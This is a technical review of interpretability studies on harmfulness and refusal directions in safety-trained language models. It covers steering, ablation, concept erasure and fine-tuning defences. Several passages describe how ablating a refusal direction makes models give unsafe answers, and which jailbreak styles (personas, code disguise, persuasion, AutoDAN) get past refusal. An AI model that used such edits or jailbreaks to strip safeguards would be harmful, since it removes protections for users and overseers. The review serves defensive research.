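Safety-trained models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two sets of prompts mixes harmfulness with refusal. Suppose a model's activations had two numbers, the first recording harmfulness and the second refusal. A harmful prompt that the model refuses would give (1, 1), and a harmless prompt that it answers would give (0, 0). The difference in means would be (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each feature's direction. Separating the features requires prompts for which only one is present, such as a harmful request that the model answers, at (1, 0), or a harmless one that it refuses, at (0, 1).

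Suppressing refusal makes a safety-trained model more likely to comply with harmful requests, so it matters which of the two a "harm direction" represents.

### The end of the request and the end of the template

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the model's answer, in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Attention gives both tokens access to the whole request.

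Removing the template's closing tokens reduced refusals of harmful AdvBench prompts from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. This suggests that the models form part of their refusal after the request ends, although the unfamiliar format could also have weakened behaviour they learned with the template in place.

To find out what each token represents, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and for harmless prompts that it answered. They then scored other prompts by which average they resembled more:

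s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

An activation with a similarity of 0.7 to the harmful average and 0.5 to the harmless average scores 0.2, so it counts as closer to the harmful prompts. At the last instruction token, activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful prompts that the model answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless prompts that it refused scored below. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by refusal.

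The harmless prompts are the better evidence because they all came from XSTest, so a change of dataset can't explain why their scores reversed. AdvBench has few harmful requests that the models answer despite the full template, so the researchers had to find more in another benchmark, Sorry-Bench. When measuring at the earlier token, they could also use requests that the models answered only without the closing tokens. The two groups of answered harmful prompts therefore probably differed in source as well as in the token measured.

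Zhao and colleagues also used the score at the last instruction token, averaged over layers, to classify single prompts. The table shows how often it classified them correctly.

| Prompts | Correct side | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless | 100% | 79% | 92% |
| Harmful, but answered | Harmful | 94% | 59% | 55% |
| Jailbreaks that add a string of odd text | Harmful | 100% | 91% | 100% |
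| Jailbreaks that use a role-play template | Harmful | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Jailbreaks that use persuasion | Harmful | 42% | 65% | 75% |

The models represented most over-refused prompts as harmless at the end of the instruction, so they seem to have refused them for some reason other than a judgement of harm. The evidence is less clear for the harmful prompts they answered, because Llama 3 and Qwen2 also represented more than 40% of these as harmless. In those cases the simpler explanation is that the model failed to recognise the harm, and the same may be true of many persuasive jailbreaks.

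### Changing the judgement or changing the answer

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. Each is the difference in mean activation between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. Because the model refused all of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, any difference between the two directions comes from the choice of token.

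In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, an angle of about 84°. The researchers call this low because refused prompts had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second is the similarity between activations and a direction rather than between two directions. Random directions would typically have a similarity closer to zero, so the overlap is small but probably real.

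Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless instructions. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction added. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusal rates alone cannot show whether a direction changed the model's judgement of an instruction or only its answer.

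The reply-inversion test, which Park and colleagues adapted for category residuals, is meant to separate harmfulness from refusal. The model must answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm, so judging a request harmful should lead it to say "Certainly", while a push towards refusal should make "No" more likely.

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests mostly left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful ones left it at "Certainly". But subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", as if it made the model more agreeable whatever the question. The other models gave similar results, though the question was worded differently for them because they sometimes answered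 the original request instead.

The test is convincing for the harmfulness direction, which moved the answer the opposite way from how a push towards refusal would. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. If adding that direction made a harmless request seem harmful but also favoured the word "No", the answer would still be "No". Asking for neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would remove this ambiguity.

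The researchers also applied the two directions to different tokens, so their comparison varies position as well as direction. They added the harmfulness direction only before the appended question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the template. Its weak effect on the earlier tokens fits the idea that refusal forms late.

A fine-tuning experiment provides ambiguous evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests and found that the requests' harmfulness scores barely changed. However, a direction computed at the last template token from the newly accepted requests still made the models refuse harmless prompts, almost as effectively as the original refusal direction did. The training seems to have left both the harmfulness and refusal signals largely in place and changed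 how the models responded to them.

### How the overlap changes with depth

The harmfulness and refusal directions are more distinct at some layers than at others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions at the same two tokens from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their cosine similarity peaks near layer 12 and is lowest in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers, rising modestly in the middle and sharply at layer 28. Elsewhere, the paper lists Qwen among the models whose two directions are more entangled, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

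Chua and colleagues also computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. They subtracted harmless answers from harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction, and harmful answers from refusals to get a refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27 in Llama, and 0.42 and 0.69 in Qwen.

The baseline for these cosine similarities is −0.5, not zero. The average for harmful answers is added in the first direction and subtracted in the second, so the similarity would be −0.5 if the three kinds of answer were equally far apart. The positive values mean that refusals differ from harmless answers partly in the same way that harmful answers do, perhaps because both mention the harmful subject. Harmfulness and refusal therefore overlap more during the answer than they appear to from the figures alone.

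Three types of successful jailbreak scored differently on harmfulness and refusal at layer 27 of Llama. Prompts that gave the model a persona scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal. Requests disguised as code scored low on both. Requests reworded by another model scored low on harmfulness but high on refusal. The model still answered them, so a high score on the refusal direction does not guarantee that the model will refuse.

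Once the model began to answer, its activations moved towards those for other harmful answers, though less for the code prompts. Chua and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. Another possible explanation is simply that harmful texts resemble each other.

### Training the two signals to occur together

If some jailbreaks work because a model registers harm without refusing, training it to produce both signals together should help. Chua and colleagues did this with a fine-tuning method they call HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). For each harmful prompt, the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

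L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the same measure for the refusal direction at the last template token, and m is a target. With m = 0.5, p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.2, the penalty is 0.3, and training reduces it by raising p_ref. For harmless prompts, there is a penalty if either value is above zero. The full loss also has similar terms for the model's answers, a term that trains the model to write refusals, and another that keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

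The table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts and refusals. Attack success is an average over four kinds of jailbreak, over-refusal is the rate on XSTest, and general ability is an average over five benchmarks.

| Model | Version | Attack success | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
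| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |

HARC made attacks succeed less often without the rise in over-refusal that ordinary fine-tuning caused. On CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, the rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1% in Llama and fell from 9.4% to 4.2% in Qwen.

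The coupling may not explain all of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, which also lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless prompts. The penalty raises each signal separately on the same harmful prompts rather than linking the two directly, although their directions did become more similar in the trained layers.

The training did little against requests disguised as code, whose success rates fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the weak harm signal in such prompts, which gives the training little to amplify. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the rate fell much further, from 69% to 24%. Further training on harmful examples can also undo the protection.

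### The same contrast at different tokens of a reasoning model

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, an open 20-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The harmfulness direction at the last instruction token had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token.

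Much of the low similarity of 0.16 comes from the choice of token. When both directions were computed at the instruction token, the similarity was 0.977, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the overlap between the two sets of prompts. Within the model's reasoning, it was 0.49. The 0.16 shows that a different direction separates harmful from harmless prompts later in the sequence, but not that this later direction represents refusal. Evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts therefore has to come from changes in behaviour.

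The evidence from reply inversion is mixed. Adding a harmfulness direction changed 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But it changed none in a repeat of the Llama experiment that matched the lengths of the vectors and included random directions for comparison. The result is therefore uncertain in Llama, the model on which Shah and colleagues trained their probes.

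Even if a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it may use harmfulness to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo 3 7B with 42 pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request in a pair to the other changed both the model's refusal signal and its moral-judgement signal. Copying only the part of the activations along the harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Copying only the part in a 16-dimensional subspace for moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal, compared with 66% of the effect on moral judgement.

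Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and little other moral content. The sample is small, and a confidence interval for the contrast between refusal and judgement included zero. About three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral subspace. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, copying the moral subspace reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for the harmfulness direction alone.

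Refusal also seems to come largely from chat training. A refusal direction computed in OLMo before that training had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the one in the finished model. Maruyama and Pace's steering results in OLMo also support this.

### One refusal direction or several

Researchers also disagree about how many directions refusal needs. Arditi and colleagues argued for one. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the findings of Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who identified several independent refusal directions and multidimensional cones. A cone contains every sum of non-negative multiples of a set of directions. For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (1, 1) but not (1, −1), although both lie in the plane they span. Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed safety directions at right angles to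 one another. Chua and colleagues cite both studies for the view that refusal occupies a richer subspace, with directions for features such as role-play and hypothetical framing.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one direction can be enough to produce refusals even if several others would also work. Ablation is a stricter test because, if the directions acted independently, removing one would leave the others able to cause a refusal.

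Wang and colleagues therefore require both tests in their definition of steering dimensionality. Let S(k) be the share of answers that remain coherent and change as intended when the researchers steer or ablate with k directions. The steering dimensionality is the number t for which

S(k+1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

in both steering and ablation. If one, two, three and five directions gave scores of 60%, 85%, 86% and 85% in both tests, for instance, t would be 2. Further directions would add almost nothing.

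One study examined two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For safety refusals, the researchers computed 200 differences between activations for harmful and harmless prompts. For refusal in general, they used 200 harmless questions, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. They summarised each set of differences with one, two, three or five directions, using k-means, SVD or principal component analysis.

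Ablating a single direction was enough to suppress safety refusals in both Llama and Qwen. General refusals, such as those caused by an instruction to decline every request, were harder to remove. Ablating five directions for general refusal hardly reduced them in Llama, and in Qwen it reduced them but made many answers incoherent. Ablating the subspace for safety refusals also had little effect on general ones, so the two kinds appear to depend on different parts of the activation.

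The general result may depend on where the researchers measured activations. They took the safety directions from the end of a prompt but the general ones from the end of a completed answer, where activations may represent features of a finished refusal instead of what leads the model to begin one. Some tests also required the edit to override an explicit instruction to refuse, which is a different problem from removing a safety response. The edit's failure with five directions therefore does not establish that refusal in general has six or more dimensions.

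Wang and colleagues also report that different directions can control safety refusals equally well. Two of their three methods provide little support for this, because k-means with one cluster returns the average difference and uncentred SVD usually returns nearly the same vector. Principal component analysis is more informative because it removes the average. It worked in Qwen but not in Llama, so only the Qwen result suggests a distinct second direction.

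*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports that one direction accounts for less of refusal in Qwen 3 models with 8 billion or more parameters than in smaller ones, so describing refusal in larger models may take more directions.

### What the dominant direction might represent

Shah and colleagues never compared their dominant direction with a refusal direction, and the result is hard to guess because their probes used every token of each prompt. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness most clearly at the last instruction token, the only position they tested that grouped prompts by harmfulness in all three models. They found refusal in the template that follows. Most tokens in a prompt come before both positions, so probes trained on every token may depend more on topic and wording than on either signal.

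However, the similarity between Shah and colleagues' probes looks more like the similarity between refusal directions than between harmfulness directions. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of CatQA's 11 categories in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for the hate, harassment and violence category had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. For refusal, the average was 0.89. If every pair of categories were equally similar, the top component would hold 64% of the energy for harmfulness and 90% for refusal. Shah and colleagues' figure of 95% is closer to the refusal figure.

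That resemblance is weak evidence, because there is another reason to expect refusal directions to be similar. The last template token is the same for every prompt, whereas the last instruction token varies, and Chang and colleagues showed that its identity can strongly affect a harm direction. Shah and colleagues' probes could also be more similar because they share the same difference in style between CatQA and Alpaca, which doesn't involve refusal.

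Even if the dominant direction represents harmfulness, it may be a poor substitute for the directions of particular categories. Zhao and colleagues used the reply-inversion test on hate prompts, subtracting a different harmfulness direction each time. Subtracting either the hate direction or the adult-content direction made Qwen2 answer "No" to every prompt. Subtracting the political-campaigning direction made it answer "No" to 32% of prompts, and subtracting the direction averaged over all categories made it answer "No" to 52%.

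The choice of layer also matters. The layers that Shah and colleagues selected for Llama's residual stream are close to the depth where Chua and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal most alike in the same model, so a direction from those layers could easily carry both signals. Two of the layers selected for the attention output, 19 and 24, are closer to the depth where the signals separate, although Chua and colleagues measured only the residual stream.

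An easy first check would be to compare the dominant direction with a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction at each layer. The reply-inversion test could then show what the dominant direction does. On harmless requests, adding a harmfulness direction should make the model answer "Certainly", whereas a refusal direction should have that effect when subtracted. Adding or subtracting a direction that reflects only the style of CatQA should not produce that answer.

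## Removing the dominant direction or the whole subspace

Ablating the dominant direction gives one indication of what it does. Removing it should lead to more harmful answers if it carries the signal that makes a model refuse, and to fewer if the model needs it to write harmful content. Shah and colleagues found little change in the number of harmful answers.

The researchers ablated either the dominant direction or all 55 probe directions at the five layers they had selected for each model. They then gave the models 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark for testing defences against jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful text, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They measured utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, but did not report MMLU scores for the residual stream.

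| Model and activation site | Ablation | Safe answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, attention output | None | 89% | 55% |
| Llama, attention output | Whole subspace | 91% | 51% |
| Llama, attention output | Dominant direction | 91% | 60% |
| Llama, residual stream | None | 89% | – |
| Llama, residual stream | Whole subspace | 94% | – |
| Llama, residual stream | Dominant direction | 92% | – |
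| Qwen | None | 92% | 61% |
| Qwen | Whole subspace | 94% | 63% |
| Qwen | Dominant direction | 92% | 62% |

### How much the results could vary by chance

With 100 prompts, a rate of 89% has a standard error of

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points. A rise from 89% to 91% is smaller than that. Because the researchers used the same prompts each time, a fairer test looks only at the prompts whose label changed. If ablation had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, so two changes would go the same way half the time. Even the largest rise, from 89% to 94%, is weak evidence. Five changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time, and this was the largest of six comparisons.

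The test also left little room for improvement, because only 11 of Llama's answers and eight of Qwen's were unsafe without ablation. For Llama's improvement to be significant at the usual 5% level, at least six of those 11 answers would have had to become safe, with no safe answers becoming unsafe.

The models had far more room to get worse, but they did not. Arditi and colleagues made models produce unsafe answers by ablating a refusal direction at every layer. Wang and colleagues suppressed safety refusals in the same Llama model by ablating one direction across the middle third of its layers. Removing Shah and colleagues' dominant direction had no such effect, so either it is not a refusal direction or their edit was too limited to stop the model from refusing.

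The MMLU results are harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues say that ablating the dominant direction causes a low decrease in utility, but Llama's accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.60. They do not say how many questions they used. The standard error would be 5 points with 100 questions, so both the rise to 0.60 and the fall to 0.51 could be noise. If they used all of the test's roughly 14,000 questions, it would be 0.4 points, and both changes would need an explanation.

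The baseline of 0.55 is low compared with Meta's published score for this model, which is about 69% with five worked examples in each prompt. Shah and colleagues may have given no examples, used a subset of the questions or applied stricter rules for extracting the answers. If the model sometimes gives a correct answer in a format the scoring program can't parse, an edit can change the score just by changing the format.

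### Removing several directions that overlap

Removing directions one after another gives a different result from removing the whole subspace they span, unless the directions are at right angles. Take two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.95, 0.31), and the activation (1, 1). Ablating u leaves (0, 1). Ablating v from that result leaves about (−0.30, 0.90), which has a length of 0.95. This second step reintroduces a component along u. Since u and v span the whole plane, removing their span leaves (0, 0).

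Repeating the two steps would eventually reach zero, but slowly, because each further removal shortens the vector by only 5%. The correct method removes the span in one step:

x′ = x − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wx

Here W is the table whose rows are the directions, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if no direction is a combination of the others. WWᵀ contains the dot products between the directions, and its inverse corrects for their overlap. Wang and colleagues used this formula for their refusal subspaces. Ablating the singular vectors v₁ to v₅₅ one at a time gives the same result because these vectors are perpendicular.

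Shah and colleagues write that they removed the subspace by "ablating every harmful direction", and refer to the formula for a single direction. This suggests that they removed the 55 directions one after another. If so, they probably left most of the subspace in place. Suppose the directions are unit vectors and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.95. Sequential ablation then removes nearly all of an activation's component along their shared direction, but leaves over 90% of a component along the difference between two of them, such as phishing minus self-harm. Removing the span would remove that component entirely.

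Ablating nearly parallel directions one after another is almost the same edit as ablating only the dominant direction. Shah and colleagues argue that the similar results of their two ablations are evidence that the subspace is low-rank. But two edits with no detectable effect will give similar results whatever the rank.

Removing the true span would be a more thorough test, but the projector removes components with small singular values as completely as the dominant direction, even though they contribute little to the effective rank. If these components are mostly noise from training on ten prompts per subcategory, the edit deletes up to 54 arbitrary dimensions of the activation along with the dominant one. A fair comparison would remove a random 55-dimensional subspace at the same layers, but Shah and colleagues do not report this control.

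### Signals that the ablation did not reach

The simplest explanation for the small effect is that the edit covered little of the model. In Llama, 64 blocks write to the residual stream, and ablating the attention output changes what only five of them write. If earlier blocks have added 10 units along the dominant direction and the attention block at layer 11 adds one more, ablating that block's output reduces the total from 11 to 10.

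Ablating a direction from the residual stream at a given layer removes everything that has accumulated along it up to that layer. But Shah and colleagues edited the residual stream no later than layer 15, so the remaining layers, about half the network, could add the signal back. Park and colleagues' residuals show one way this could happen. Adding a vector at one layer increased general harm at later layers, even though the vector was at right angles to general harm at the layer where it was added.

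Later layers can also partly compensate for a removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that after one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer made up for some of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such self-repair in the later layers of several models, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

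In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing in the model reacts to the damage. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the difference in score between the right and wrong answers. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed. Fifty-two components opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, 16 reinforced it, and 13 had no reliable response.

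The opposing components, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, are already active before any ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 3. Removing the neuron also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. An observer who expected a fall of 10 might conclude that the model had repaired itself.

This mechanism makes a component look less important than its direct contribution would suggest, but it can't easily explain why an ablation would have almost no effect. In the same experiments, replacing the main neurons' values with those for the opposite answer still cut the difference in score by more than half.

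Their analysis also clarifies what setting a direction to zero does. They describe every such edit as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the edit sets, m is the midpoint between the normal values for two matched prompts, and Δ is the other prompt's value minus the tested prompt's value. A dose of 1 keeps the tested prompt's own value, 0 gives the midpoint, and −1 gives the other prompt's value.

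In the earlier example, the value is 9 for a harmful prompt and 6 for a harmless one, so m is 7.5, Δ is −3, and setting the value to zero gives a dose of −5. If the two values were 1 and −1, the same edit would give a dose of 0 and remove exactly the difference between them. Shah and colleagues do not report the average values along their directions, so the dose they applied is unknown. Ahmad and colleagues tested only individual neurons on a single task, but the arithmetic applies to any direction.

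### What linear concept erasure guarantees

Shah and colleagues suggest that ablation did little because other directions still carried information about harm, as the success of their second-round probes indicates. Linear concept erasure offers a way to remove all the information about harm that a linear classifier could use.

An early method, iterative nullspace projection, comes from *Null It Out* (2020). It continues the cycle behind the second-round probes until new classifiers do no better than chance. The final edit is the product of all the projections:

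P = PₘPₘ₋₁…P₀

Each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the product removes their whole span. Shah and colleagues' 55 directions are not mutually orthogonal because each probe was trained on unedited activations.

The iterative method can remove much more than the concept. *LEACE* (2023) reports that using it to erase part-of-speech information from the language model BERT removed 360 of the 768 activation dimensions in twenty rounds, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference in means hid gender information about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, while changing the rest of the space less.

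The difference in means works so well because, as *LEACE* proves, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for that class's average activation. For any convex loss, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score. So if every class has the same average activation, the classifier can do no better than one that gives every example that same score.

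Ablating a probe's direction does not generally make the averages equal. In the earlier example, the difference in means was (2, 2), and the best probe pointed along (0.5, 2). Ablating that direction leaves a difference of about (1.41, −0.35), 51% as long as the original. A new probe can use what remains, as Shah and colleagues' second-round probes may have done.

The method that *LEACE* introduces, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two classes, its formula reduces to

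x′ = x − [q·(x − μ) / (q·Δμ)] Δμ

where μ is the average of all activations, Δμ is the difference in means, and q = Σ⁻¹Δμ, with Σ the covariance of the activations. The method measures the concept along the probe's direction, q, but subtracts along the difference in means. If the harmless average is (0, 0), the harmful average is (2, 2) and the classes are equally common, μ is (1, 1). The edit moves both averages to (1, 1), so it also avoids forcing activations towards an arbitrary zero.

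*MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary difference-in-means ablation is a special case of this method. The two are equivalent when activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in every direction, which is rarely true in language models.

Erasing a concept from a whole network requires fitting edits to the layers in order, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at the next. Edits fitted separately to the original model may leave part of the concept in place. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which edits the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the second, fits a new edit there, and repeats this for each remaining layer.

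Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B in this way raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions left the error at 0.69. A cruder method that also makes the class averages equal raised it to 3.24. Much of the damage from an ablation can therefore come from the removal method, and any fall in MMLU after ablating harm directions may have the same cause.

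He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee of equal averages holds exactly only for the data used to fit the edit, and that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may also use information that no linear probe can find.

Even linear information can survive within subgroups. Suppose that, after erasure, one remaining number in the activation takes these values:

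| Subject | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2 (eight prompts) | 5 (two prompts) |
| Cooking | −3 (two prompts) | 0 (eight prompts) |

The harmful and harmless prompts both have an average score of 1, so the guarantee holds. But within each subject, harmful prompts score exactly 3 points lower than harmless ones, so a model that also represents the subject could still distinguish the two.

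He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the two labels are associated. No edit can make the averages equal both overall and within each subject while keeping a linear signal for the subject. They also tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. In all four models, some information about the erased attribute remained within subgroups.

Fitting the method to CatQA questions and Alpaca prompts would equalise their average style as well as their average harmfulness, so matched prompts matter as much for erasure as for finding the directions.

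### Recognising harm and writing it

Completely erasing a model's ability to detect harmful requests would not necessarily stop it from answering them. Shah and colleagues' directions reflect the content of the model's input, and a model that can no longer detect that a question is about making a weapon may still contain the information needed to answer it.

The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned wrote fewer harmful answers but could still recognise harm. Further training on harmful examples largely restored those answers, which suggests that most of the underlying knowledge had survived. But some answers after this training looked like harmful instructions and had no usable content.

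*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also separates the two functions, using causal analysis to attribute recognition of a harmful prompt to early layers and harmful output mainly to MLP blocks in late layers. If Llama works the same way, ablating attention outputs at layers 11 to 24 would not remove the outputs of the MLP blocks that matter most for harmful answers.

Removing a subspace can work when its directions are closely tied to the output. Toxic language, such as insults and slurs, is a simpler target than harmful instructions because individual words account for much of it. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports that removing a toxic subspace reduced toxicity. Removing random subspaces of the same size had little effect and sometimes increased it. The toxic subspace generally covered less than 1% of the activation's dimensions, so small size alone does not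 explain the weak result of Shah and colleagues, whose subspace covered at most 55 of 4,096 dimensions (1.3%).

*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) describes how the GloSS method chooses its directions. It collects candidates from differences between activations for toxic and non-toxic text, then keeps those that overlap most with toxic words in the model's vocabulary. It removes the resulting subspace from the weights of the MLP blocks instead of editing activations as the model runs. If W is the matrix with which a block writes its output and P projects onto the subspace, the edited matrix is

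W′ = (I − P)W

An edited block can't write to the subspace on any input, so it can't rebuild the signal there, although unedited blocks still can.

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) ties its directions to the output even more directly. For each toxic word, it computes the direction in which a small change to the final layer's activation would most increase the probability of that word. It stacks these directions, takes their top singular vectors and removes a chosen fraction β of the activation's component in their span:

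x′ = x − βPx

Setting β = 1 removes the component entirely (full ablation), and β = 0.5 halves it. No later layer can restore the signal because the model converts the edited activation straight into word probabilities.

Editing earlier layers can seriously damage a model's ability to predict text. *GloSS over Toxicity* found that Mistral-7B's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 9.7 to 231.7 when the edits began at layer 2 instead of layer 3.

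The shared part of a set of directions can also contain information that the model needs for ordinary text. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) found that differences between toxic and non-toxic text also carried general information about syntax and meaning. Its method, ProFS, therefore removes the component of these differences along an average direction before computing the toxic subspace, so that the edit spares common harmless words. Shah and colleagues took no comparable step, so their dominant direction may contain similar information.

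## Steering along the dominant direction

Ablating the dominant direction barely changed how many answers were safe, but steering along it had a much larger effect. Shah and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the direction from each activation and then restored the activation's original length:

x′ = |x| (x − αv) / |x − αv|

Here v is the dominant direction at that layer, α is the steering strength and |x| is the length of x. In the main experiments x was the attention output. They steered at the same five layers as in the ablation experiments.

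### How far a given strength turns an activation

The edit keeps the length of x the same, so it rotates x away from v and towards −v, within the plane that contains x and v. The angle of rotation depends on the length of x.

An activation of length 10 that has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with v is at an angle of 78° to v. Its component along v is 2, and its component at right angles to v is 9.8. Steering with α = 2 subtracts 2v, which leaves components of 0 and 9.8, and restoring the original length changes these to 0 and 10. The activation is now at 90° to v, so it has turned by about 12°.

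If the activation has length 1, its components are 0.2 and 0.98. Subtracting 2v gives (−1.8, 0.98), and restoring the length gives (−0.88, 0.48). The same strength that changed the first activation only slightly has turned this one by about 73°, so that it now points mostly along −v. Its component at right angles to v, which holds everything else the activation represented, has shrunk by about half.

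In general, if c is the original cosine similarity and t is α/|x|, the new cosine similarity is

c′ = (c − t) / √(1 − 2ct + t²)

As α increases, c′ approaches −1, so every activation eventually points nearly along −v, regardless of the prompt. Shah and colleagues do not report the lengths of their activations, so we can't convert their steering strengths into angles or compare strengths between Llama and Qwen.

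*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that when an activation's length is held fixed, ablation rotates it to exactly 90° from the direction, while adding a vector can rotate it by any angle short of 180°. In the first example above, steering with α = 2 therefore has the same effect as ablation followed by rescaling.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the formula on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including Shah and colleagues' Llama model. They steered the residual stream for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Restoring the activation's length made little difference, unsurprisingly, because these models rescale the input to each block. Large rotations could greatly raise perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy. For a strong rotation to a fixed angle, letting the activation grow 20% longer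 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly rotated activation of fixed length has too little room for other information.

Length matters more in the attention output, because the model adds this vector to the residual stream without rescaling it. Restoring the length limits the edit's change to the residual stream at that layer to at most 2|x|, however large α is. In the two examples, the 12° turn changes the residual stream by 2.0 and the 73° turn changes it by only 1.2. By contrast, steering the residual stream itself with a large α overwrites everything that earlier layers have added to it.

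### Results on harmful prompts and an automated attack

Shah and colleagues tested steering on the same 100 JailbreakBench prompts they had used for ablation, again using Llama Guard 3 to label the answers. They then tested it against AutoDAN, an attack that repeatedly selects and recombines promising versions of a prompt. For this test they drew 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and used the steering strength that had done best on JailbreakBench, 2.0 for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen.

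| Model and activation site | Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, attention output | Safe answers | 89% | Up to 100% |
| Llama, attention output | Attack success | 94% | 50% |
| Llama, residual stream | Safe answers | 89% | At most about 92% |
| Qwen | Safe answers | 92% | Higher, but below 100% |
| Qwen | Attack success | 100% | 100% |

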